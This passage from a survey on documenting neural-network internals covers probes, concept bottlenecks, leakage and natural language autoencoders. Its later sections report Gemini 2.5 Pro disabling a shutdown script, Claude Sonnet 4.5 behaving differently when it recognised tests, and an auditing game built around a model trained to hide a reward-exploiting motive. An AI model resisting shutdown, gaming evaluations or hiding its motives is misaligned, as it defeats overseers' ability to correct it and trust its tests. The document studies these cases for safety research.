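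Shone and Dunlap's best example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, though it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron if judged by its inputs, because the two topics are unrelated. The gate is open only when the neuron's output is negative, as in the second row of the table of invented scores, so "John" is the reading of −w. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

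An engineer relying on that description would have a label for the neuron without knowing what it does. Cammarata reports the same kind of error with the *Titanic* neuron. Some of its "unrelated" firings came just before the word "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

Shone and Dunlap use the output side to answer three long-standing objections to neurons:

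- Neurons fire on unrelated inputs. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- Representations change from layer to layer, so it would be hard to compare neurons in different layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.
- Facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact.

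The answer to the first objection partly shifts the question from when the neuron fires to what it does. "Adds John" clearly describes the neuron's effect, but an inspector would still have to work out which of the many possible mentions of a John will make it fire. The entry needs one field for the effect and another for when the neuron fires, and for this neuron the second would still be a list of unrelated topics. The answer to the third objection means that a fact has no single entry, so a reviewer checking whether a model has stored a fact would have to find and read a whole set of entries.

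"John" is also an easy case for the lens because it is a single token and layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where representations are closely tied to the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the basic lens covers only single-token concepts and that its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic traced part of the noise to certain positions that corrupt the average, and released an improved version, the J++ lens, that mostly discards them. Giving a neuron's address doesn't require a second tool, but describing its effect in readable terms does, and an entry should state which lens produced the description.

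### Scale, test data and groups

The 2.9% figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit on the rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. The number rose with model size in all four of the tested families that don't use a mixture of experts. To account for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model to that accuracy, a reviewer could have to read about 286,000 entries.

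The group also found that Goodfire had left one block of neurons untouched, the shared expert that processes every token. With that block counted, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. That is still sparse, so the correction weakens Goodfire's result but doesn't overturn it. The group found a more troubling result in two other mixture-of-experts models, where neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. If the same is true there, an entry for an expert neuron would have to include which tokens the router sends to that expert.

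Test data is another weak point. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what text Goodfire used and argues that a description should be judged on unfamiliar inputs, such as patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, system prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does. These are reasonable demands for safety documentation, because the inputs that worry a reviewer are often unlike ordinary text. Shone and Dunlap themselves cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset.

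The useful unit may also turn out to be a small group of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups that recur across many inputs, without deciding in advance what the groups should do. One group of six neurons helps a model choose the word "an". Switching off all six changed the model's predictions drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. (KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are identical.) Keeping those six, plus four neurons that are always on, and removing all the other neurons in the same six layers gave a divergence of only 0.053.

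An entry for this group could be short and testable, listing six fixed addresses, one function and a measured effect. But the network's layout doesn't mark which neurons belong together. Someone has to find the group with a search method, and a different method might select different neurons. Documenting groups would therefore lose part of the advantage that neurons have over latents.

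## The case for specifying named concepts first

Researchers can describe a latent or a group of neurons only after finding it in a trained network. In the approach closest to ordinary engineering, people instead start by writing down the concepts that matter for the task, such as "pedestrian" or "bone spur". They then check a trained network against the list or build a new network to match it.

When engineers start from a list of required concepts, a mismatch between the list and the network is a fault in the network, not in the documentation. A network that must represent "pedestrian" but confuses pedestrians with road signs fails its specification, just as a sensor does when it misses its tolerance. By contrast, if a catalogue of learned features says that a latent stands for French text and the latent fires on Spanish, the error is in the catalogue. Criteria such as "necessary" and "feasible",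 which barely apply to a feature that training happened to produce, also become useful again, because engineers can ask whether the task needs a concept and whether a network can learn it.

### Writing the list

Developers often use learned components for the concepts that are hardest to define. Nobody can write a full definition of what a pedestrian looks like, so a network learns one from pictures, and safety engineers have no specification to assess it against. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) proposes deriving a widely accepted benchmark for such a concept and using it to find gaps in both the training data and the trained model. If the benchmark says that a pedestrian may be pushing a bicycle, and the training data has no such pictures, an engineer can find that gap before anyone drives the car. According to *Machine learning with requirements*,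 the pedestrian whom an Uber test vehicle killed in March 2018 was pushing a bicycle across the street.

The same manifesto gives an example of models breaking written requirements that developers had left out of training. The ROAD-R dataset combines 22 driving videos with 243 logical rules about which labels can go together, such as the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Researchers trained six leading video models on the dataset, and at least 89% of the predictions broke one or more rules, whatever threshold the researchers set for reporting a label. Some of the human labels in the training data also broke rules.

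These rules concern only the network's outputs, so engineers can test them without knowing anything about its internals. To test a rule about an internal concept, they first need a way to locate the concept.

### Probes and concept activation vectors

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a named concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used probes to find directions that they call concept activation vectors. To find one for "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. In one case, 30 pictures of each concept were enough.

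A probe may detect a concept that the network never uses, even if the probe is perfectly accurate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and cites experiments in which probes recovered information from randomised representations.

Kim and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second step, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). It measures whether a small nudge along the arrow would raise the network's score for a class:

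S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

TCAV score = (pictures of the class with S(x) > 0) / (all pictures of the class)

Here h is the score for a class such as "zebra", and the gradient ∇h(x) lists how fast that score rises as each neuron's output rises. The concept activation vector, scaled to length 1, is v. Suppose the layer has two neurons and v is (0.6, 0.8). With invented gradients for four pictures of zebras, the calculation is:

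| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| D | (0, 3) | 2.4 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Pictures B and D count equally, although the sensitivity in D is twelve times as large. An entry that gave only the TCAV score would therefore show how often the concept pushes towards "zebra" but not how strongly.

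Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a concept vector. To screen out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues recompute each concept's vector against different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test eliminated "dotted", which had a high score for zebras at one layer of an image classifier. They also trained networks on pictures with printed captions, some of which were wrong. Removing the captions showed how much each network relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched the result.

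The medical example in the TCAV paper shows the advantage of listing concepts first. A network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. Doctors associate a certain kind of aneurysm with grades above 1, but the aneurysms had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1. Consistent with that score, the network often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). A doctor consulted for the study wanted to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. Medical knowledge supplied the requirement, and the network's departure from it pointed to a fault, though TCAV offered no way to correct it.

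Naming a concept in advance also doesn't guarantee that the arrow matches the name. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the arrow for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the example pictures showed people in suits. Arrows for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to overlap, so a nudge along one partly moves along the other. An entry based on a probe should identify the example pictures as well as the concept, because the pictures determine what the probe detects.

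### Con_spec: requirements that a solver can check

TCAV produces a statistic, whereas engineers usually want a statement that is either true or false. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a language called Con_spec for writing such statements about image classifiers. Its basic statements are that the network predicts a certain class and that one concept is stronger than another in a given picture. Users can join these with "and", "or" and "not". A typical requirement is:

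predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

Whenever the network answers "truck", its activation should represent "wheels" more strongly than "ears". Comparing two concepts avoids having to choose a threshold above which "wheels" counts as present.

The team tested a ResNet18, a common image classifier, using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of 512 numbers, and gives matching pictures and captions similar lists. The check has four steps.

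1. Feed CLIP several captions for a concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average the results to get a direction for the concept. This requires no labelled pictures.
2. Learn a map from the ResNet's activations to CLIP's picture lists. With w for the ResNet's activation, the map is z = M·w + d, where training chooses M and d to bring z as close as possible to CLIP's own list for the same picture.
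3. Measure the strength of a concept by the cosine similarity between z and the concept's direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
4. Give a solver a region of activations and have it search for a counterexample, meaning an activation that the ResNet classifies as a truck although ears are at least as strong as wheels. If there is none, the requirement holds throughout the region.

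The search takes only seconds because it starts from the activations instead of the pixels. Only one linear layer of the ResNet comes after the activations, so every condition in the search is a linear inequality.

Mangal and colleagues derived their list of requirements from RIVAL-10, a set of 26,000 pictures in ten classes, with human labels for 18 attributes. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training pictures had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes, including wheels and metallic, and pairing each with the 12 irrelevant ones gave 72 requirements. The total for all ten classes was 522. The team expects experts to write the requirements in practice.

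The requirements for trucks, except those about text, held at consistently high rates on ordinary test pictures. Proving them for a whole region was much harder. The first region was a box that ran from the lowest to the highest value of each of the 512 numbers, across all the pictures that the ResNet classified as trucks. The solver found violations in this box. The requirement "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > coloured eyes" had a large violation. A box based only on correctly classified trucks had smaller violations. The team gives no overall pass rate but concludes that the properties hold only in small regions.

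To get smaller regions, Mangal and colleagues used property inference, a method that Gopinath and colleagues introduced in 2019. It finds patterns of on and off neurons in a hidden layer that many inputs with the same output share. Each pattern gives a rule such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network outputs 'truck'". Engineers can check such a rule formally, but they can't tell from it what the pattern represents. The team used the patterns to divide the trucks into 11 boxes and the cars into 10, then tested the named concepts in each. Violations were smaller still, and different boxes satisfied different requirements, which suggests that the network recognises trucks in several ways. Every requirement held in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes, but each of these contained just one activation.

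Both failures and proofs are hard to interpret here. A box contains many combinations of numbers that no real picture would produce, and Mangal and colleagues found that violations often came from this kind of noise. In a very small box, wheels may be stronger than ears at every point, whatever the network answers. The requirement then holds, but it doesn't show that the network used the wheels, so the objection to probes applies again.

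The proof also depends on the map, which accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's lists. In one example, the ResNet misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the picture correctly, but it classified the ResNet's activation, passed through the map, as a ship. The team presents this as evidence that the map is imperfect. The example is also mildly reassuring, because if the map always reproduced CLIP's answer, engineers would learn about CLIP and miss the ResNet's mistakes.

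### Building the network to the list

If developers have not yet trained the network, they can give the concepts a fixed place in it. A concept bottleneck model predicts the concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from the concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a knee X-ray x, ĉ is a list of values for concepts such as "bone spurs" and "joint space narrowing", and ŷ is the severity of the arthritis. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) shows that developers can convert most networks to this design by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match its concept. This answers the objection to probes, because information from the X-ray can reach ŷ only through these neurons.

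They compared three ways of training the two parts. The knee task had ten concepts, which radiologists had graded. The bird task had 200 species and 112 concepts, such as wing colour, from the CUB dataset.

| Training | What f learns from | Typical error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predictions of a finished g | 0.418 | 24.3% |
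| Joint | Predictions of g, while g is still learning | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

In joint training, both parts minimise the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, so λ sets how much the concepts matter. The bottleneck did not increase the error in the answer on the knee task, and increased it by a few percentage points on the bird task. It got about 3% of the bird concept values wrong, compared with 9% for probes reading them from an ordinary network.

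Users can also correct a concept's value by hand. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can change that value, and f then recalculates the grade. In a simulation, correcting two of the ten concept values cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when all ten were corrected, since f had learned from true values.

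Correction also tests an entry. If a neuron stands for "bone spurs", setting it to the true value should usually improve the answer. Few other methods give an engineer such a direct way to set a pass mark. In a joint model with a very low λ, correcting the concepts made the answers slightly worse, which showed that the neurons did not match their names well.

The results for birds need more caution. Because the concept labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". A correction therefore gives the model a fact about the species, even if the bird in the photograph looks different. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic. Later studies that use the same labels have the same problem.

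### Leakage

A neuron for "striped" usually outputs a probability, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose half the striped animals in a dataset are zebras and half are tigers, and the neuron outputs 0.9 for every zebra and 0.8 for every tiger. Both values mean "striped", so the neuron detects its concept perfectly. But f can use the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 to tell zebras from tigers, a distinction unrelated to whether they are striped.

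This is called leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer y, in bits. It is 1 bit for someone who knows only that the animal is striped (c) and zero for someone who also knows the neuron's output (ĉ). The leakage is the difference, 1 bit, which is enough to determine the answer.

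Leakage can occur even when the concepts are irrelevant to the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a bottleneck model to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the fours and fives from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A model using only those true values could do no better than 50%, but theirs reached 69%. The predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much it resembles a 4, and f could use these resemblances to separate odd digits from even ones.

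In another experiment, the answer depended on three concepts, but the bottleneck had neurons for only two. A model that used the true yes-or-no values of those two concepts achieved an AUC of 0.875. (AUC measures how well a model separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.) The bottleneck achieved 0.999 because its two neurons also encoded information about the missing concept. Anyone reading the neurons' labels would have thought the model needed only two concepts.

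Three obvious repairs did not solve the problem:

- Training g before f doesn't prevent leakage. The digits experiment already did this.
- Adding a spare neuron for the missing concept did not work, because the spare neuron did not reliably learn it and the named neurons still carried information about other concepts.
- Making the concept values uncorrelated also failed, because two values can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

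A stricter repair is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to f. This removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, but it usually lowers accuracy. Rounding is also not guaranteed to work, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could reveal a surprising amount about the data.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, keeps yes-or-no concepts but recovers accuracy by learning which ones tend to go together. The model learns a set of typical combinations, such as black wings with a black body. When a user corrects a concept, the model updates the weight of each combination by Bayes' rule:

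new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the corrected value in that combination

Suppose there are two equally likely combinations. In one, a black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9, and in the other, each has a probability of 0.1. If a user confirms that the crown is black, the probability of the first combination rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat rises from 0.5 to 0.82. An ordinary bottleneck would leave the probability of a black throat at 0.5.

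On the bird task, Park's model was 72.4% accurate before any corrections, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary yes-or-no bottleneck. With five corrections, Park's model reached 96.9% and the ordinary bottleneck 76.8%. Park also reports no leakage. The gain from corrections is impressive, but the concept labels are again species-wide, so the user is in effect answering five questions about the species.

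*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries a different repair, replacing the list of concept values with a written caption. A separate classifier predicts the answer from the caption alone. Because the two parts learn independently, no training signal rewards captions that contain hidden clues for the classifier. The drawback for documentation is that captions are free text, with no fixed set of units to write entries for.

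### When the list is too short

Preventing leakage makes an incomplete concept list more harmful, because a network that may use only the listed concepts cannot do the task well if the list omits something important. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a list for classifying animals that omits "scales", which a model needs to recognise reptiles. A list for grading arthritis is likely to be fairly complete because doctors already define the grades by such concepts, but most tasks have no such list.

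The paper argues that incomplete lists are normal, so some leakage is necessary. To keep the leakage harmless, the model should hold the unlisted information separate from the part that a user changes when correcting a concept. This requires an additional training term: the error in the answer when all the listed concepts are set to their true values. Minimising this error trains f to respond properly to corrections while still using the unlisted information it needs.

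The main test used a bird list shortened to 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concept neurons and 500 unlabelled ones, trained with the additional term, identified 73.3%. It detected the listed concepts almost as well as the strict bottleneck and responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five neurons with the most weight for each species. On average, the model with unlabelled neurons shared 4.3 of the five with the strict one, close to the 4.5 that two strict models shared with each other. Without the additional term, it shared 2.0.

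This is good evidence that leakage need not corrupt the entries for the listed concepts, but it is less useful to a reviewer who wants to understand the whole model. The 500 unlabelled neurons have no entries, yet the model's extra accuracy of about 26 percentage points depends on them. Espinosa Zarlenga correctly replies that a strict model with the same list would explain no more and would be much less accurate. The paper also accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, such as relying on a coincidence in the training data, but sets this risk aside because all neural networks can learn them. A safety reviewer still has to consider it, because a shortcut through an unlabelled neuron would not appear in any entry.

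### Concept bottlenecks in language models

The problem of incomplete lists is harder for language models, because they must handle almost any subject. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a bottleneck may discard information that the task needs but the list does not cover. Researchers have nevertheless begun to build language models with such bottlenecks. The position paper *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should treat concepts as a basic design choice, like the way a model divides text into tokens.

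In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a bottleneck to existing language models. For text classification, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, which gave between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset. They then used a second model to score how well each text matched each concept. On all four datasets, the bottleneck model was about as accurate as an ordinary fine-tuned model. On film reviews, for example, it scored 94.1%, compared with 94.6% for the fine-tuned model, and on two of the datasets it scored slightly higher.

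Part of this accuracy comes from a step that makes the labels less trustworthy. Before training the concept neurons, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score for a text to zero if ChatGPT had suggested the concept for a class other than the text's correct one. If a negative restaurant review praises the food, the concept "delicious food" scores zero because ChatGPT suggested it for the positive class. This step raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average, but it also trains the neuron to detect whether the whole review is positive. The label "delicious food" would then be partly wrong, for much the same reason as in the leakage experiments.

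Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, went much further in August 2026 with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with a bottleneck from the start. Their software first extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with those concepts. Each concept has a "semantic card" with a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. The cards existed before the model did, so they are closer to a specification than any catalogue of latents is.

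The concepts contribute to the model's output by simple addition. The score for a possible word y is:

score(y) = sum of the contributions of all concepts + remainder

To use invented numbers, the score for "goal" might be 2.6, the sum of 2.0 from "sports", −0.3 from "contract law" and 0.9 from the remainder, which covers whatever the list of concepts omits. Switching off "sports" at this layer would reduce the score to exactly 0.6, so an engineer can predict the effect without running the model again. Because the model outputs the remainder for every word, a reviewer can see how much of an answer the named concepts account for, which they can't see with a strict bottleneck or a probe.

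Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In tests across a thousandfold range of computing power, the performance penalty from the bottleneck stayed small and did not grow. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. This is the best evidence so far that a long list of named concepts is feasible for a general language model, though the leading models are far larger than 8 billion parameters.

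The cards can be inaccurate even though the sum is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The unit's reported contribution would be correct, but its card would be incomplete. The sum also starts at the concept layer, so it doesn't explain how the rest of the network activates the "sports" unit. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

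## The case against a standing catalogue

Dictionaries, neuron atlases and concept lists require people to write entries before they know which ones they will need. Supporters of the fourth view start from a question, such as why a model answered in the wrong language, and pick whatever internal unit helps answer it. The unit may be a latent in one investigation and a direction computed from two prompts in the next. They would then record the question, the method and the answer instead of maintaining a permanent list of parts.

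Two teams that did much of the work on dictionaries, one at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, have moved towards this view. Both were explaining their research priorities, and neither proposed a rule for documentation, so applying their arguments to catalogues goes beyond what they claimed.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that the DeepMind team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses a safety problem and measures progress with a "proxy task", an objective test on a current model that stands in for the problem it expects in future ones. It tries the simplest methods first, including methods that never look inside the model. McDougall and Conmy, who co-wrote the paper, also released the huge Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries that month.

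Their main example concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that somebody is testing it. Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a misalignment rate of 0%, largely because the model had become much better at spotting tests. Anthropic researchers then took activations from a prompt like "you're in a test" and from one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model ran:

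v = a(test) − a(real user)

new activation = a − s × v

Here a is an activation and s sets the strength of the change. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. A full record of this work would need the two prompts, the layers, the strength and the two rates, but it would not need a catalogue. It would also need a check for side effects, because Nanda and colleagues warn that it is hard to show that reduced awareness, rather than the intervention itself, caused such a change in behaviour.

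The team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. Nobody could say what reducing the reconstruction error, without eliminating it, meant for anyone using the SAE. The team learned more by trying SAEs on tasks. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations researchers did not expect, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want. This is a problem for a catalogue, because readers who look something up usually have a concept in mind already.

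In another case, the team solved the problem without examining the network's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems in a computer terminal and was warned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

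Nanda and colleagues gave up complete reverse-engineering as a goal, reconstruction error as a measure of success, and most of their SAE research. They kept probes, steering and the use of SAEs for discovery. They also adopted a stricter standard of evidence. They give more weight to a vector that was made from evaluation-related prompts and measurably increases blackmail than to a latent that affects behaviour and whose web page suggests that it represents evaluation awareness. By that standard, most existing catalogue entries are still hypotheses.

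They call reverse-engineering networks one bet among several, and don't argue that others should stop. Many researchers were still doing it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the pragmatic approach had 30 to 60 full-time researchers, and its page on *Reverse engineering* estimated 100 to 200 for the older programme.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, on 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That means monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write down, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including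 real cyberattacks and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

DeepMind's researchers dropped full decomposition partly because simpler methods were often enough. Anthropic's reasons differ, because some of those methods are failing and so its team needs tools that read activations. The DeepMind team settled the shutdown case by reading the model's written reasoning, a technique Lindsey expects to become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

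The team at Anthropic has given up full decomposition as its main goal. That goal was the strongest reason to expect that somebody would one day finish a catalogue. Anthropic has kept its basic research on how models reason and generalise, and it has not abandoned dictionaries. In June 2026, researchers in its fellowship programme published a new kind of SAE and called SAEs a valuable tool.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

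*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the most developed alternative to a catalogue, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA uses two modified copies of the model under study to describe an activation in a few paragraphs of ordinary English.

1. Researchers take an activation from a middle or late layer of the model and scale it to length 1.
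2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe the activation. The activation itself takes the place of one token in the prompt. The verbaliser then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces an activation.
4. Training compares this activation with the original and adjusts both copies to bring the two closer together.

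With h for the original activation and z for the explanation, the quantity to minimise is:

loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because researchers know the right answer for each explanation. The verbaliser requires reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

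Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not reward explanations for being true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers began writing garbled text while reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the source text written by Claude Opus 4.5, then added a penalty that keeps the verbaliser's writing close to normal language. They also checked for a private code between the copies by shuffling the explanations' paragraphs, rewording them and translating them into French. Reconstruction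 became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the plain meaning of the words.

### What NLAs have found

The clearest success was tracing a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations kept mentioning Russian well before the model switched languages, and in one transcript before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The team therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data, so the conclusion no longer depended on the NLA being right.

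Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an implanted motive to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such biases. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide the reason. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting such biases.

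In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect the habits, and did not significantly increase the number they found.

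This is a real advantage, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and the researchers had helped it in two ways. They placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the target, so its weights held knowledge of the invented study. The explanation "known reward model biases" could have come partly from those weights rather than from the activation. This may not matter to an auditor looking for the motive, but somebody documenting what the activation contains needs to know which parts of the explanation came from it.

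### Errors, and what is left to document

NLA explanations often contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims were also more reliable when they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

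Anyone can catch these mistakes by rereading the passage. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with. For evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on indirect tests. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 explanations mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. But in the blackmail test, the NLA flagged awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning revealed. The team recommends using the rates only for comparisons.

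Without a fixed list of features, the main thing left to document is the instrument. Most of such a record can be filled in for the Opus 4.6 NLA:

| Field | NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| What it reads | Activations about two-thirds of the way through the model |
| Training data | About 95% ordinary text, the rest from transcripts of earlier Claude models |
| False claims about the text | Frequent; fewer about themes than about details |
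| False claims about the model's reasoning | Rate unknown |
| Evaluation awareness in ordinary coding sessions | Flagged in 2 of 50, both about designing evaluations |
| Repeatability | Wording varies, because the verbaliser samples its words at random |
| Practical limit | About 10,000 tokens per transcript |
| Version | Often trained on an early snapshot of the model; seems to work on later ones, without careful study |

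The row with the unknown rate is the most serious gap, since a reviewer would mostly want an NLA for reading the model's reasoning. The record is still much shorter than a catalogue, and people can keep it up to date. The tools also suit this kind of record. Neuronpedia hosts NLAs for open models and accepts new ones from outside researchers, and the J++ lens could directly replace the older Jacobian lens because both are a single linear map at each layer.

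### Documenting behaviour alone

A more radical position would leave internals out of the documentation. A system helps or harms people through its behaviour, so engineers could specify and test that behaviour and treat the network as a sealed part. The shutdown case supports this, since changing the prompt both tested the explanation and fixed the problem. Nanda and colleagues add that they no longer consider methods that look inside a model inherently more rigorous.

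Little published work supports the full position. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported years of scepticism about mechanistic interpretability and called its disappointing results foreseeable. But a person can doubt that researchers will ever explain a network's mechanisms and still think that some facts about its internals should be recorded.

The Sonnet 4.5 results are the best argument against relying on behaviour alone. The model would have met a specification that required a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, but changing its activations showed that the tests were measuring something else. Supporters of behavioural specifications can answer that the tests were unrealistic and that engineers should improve them. Nanda and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep making tests realistic enough as models improve. If they are right, behavioural results need an accompanying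 record of whether the model recognised the test, and producing that record requires examining the model's internals.

### The cataloguers' reply

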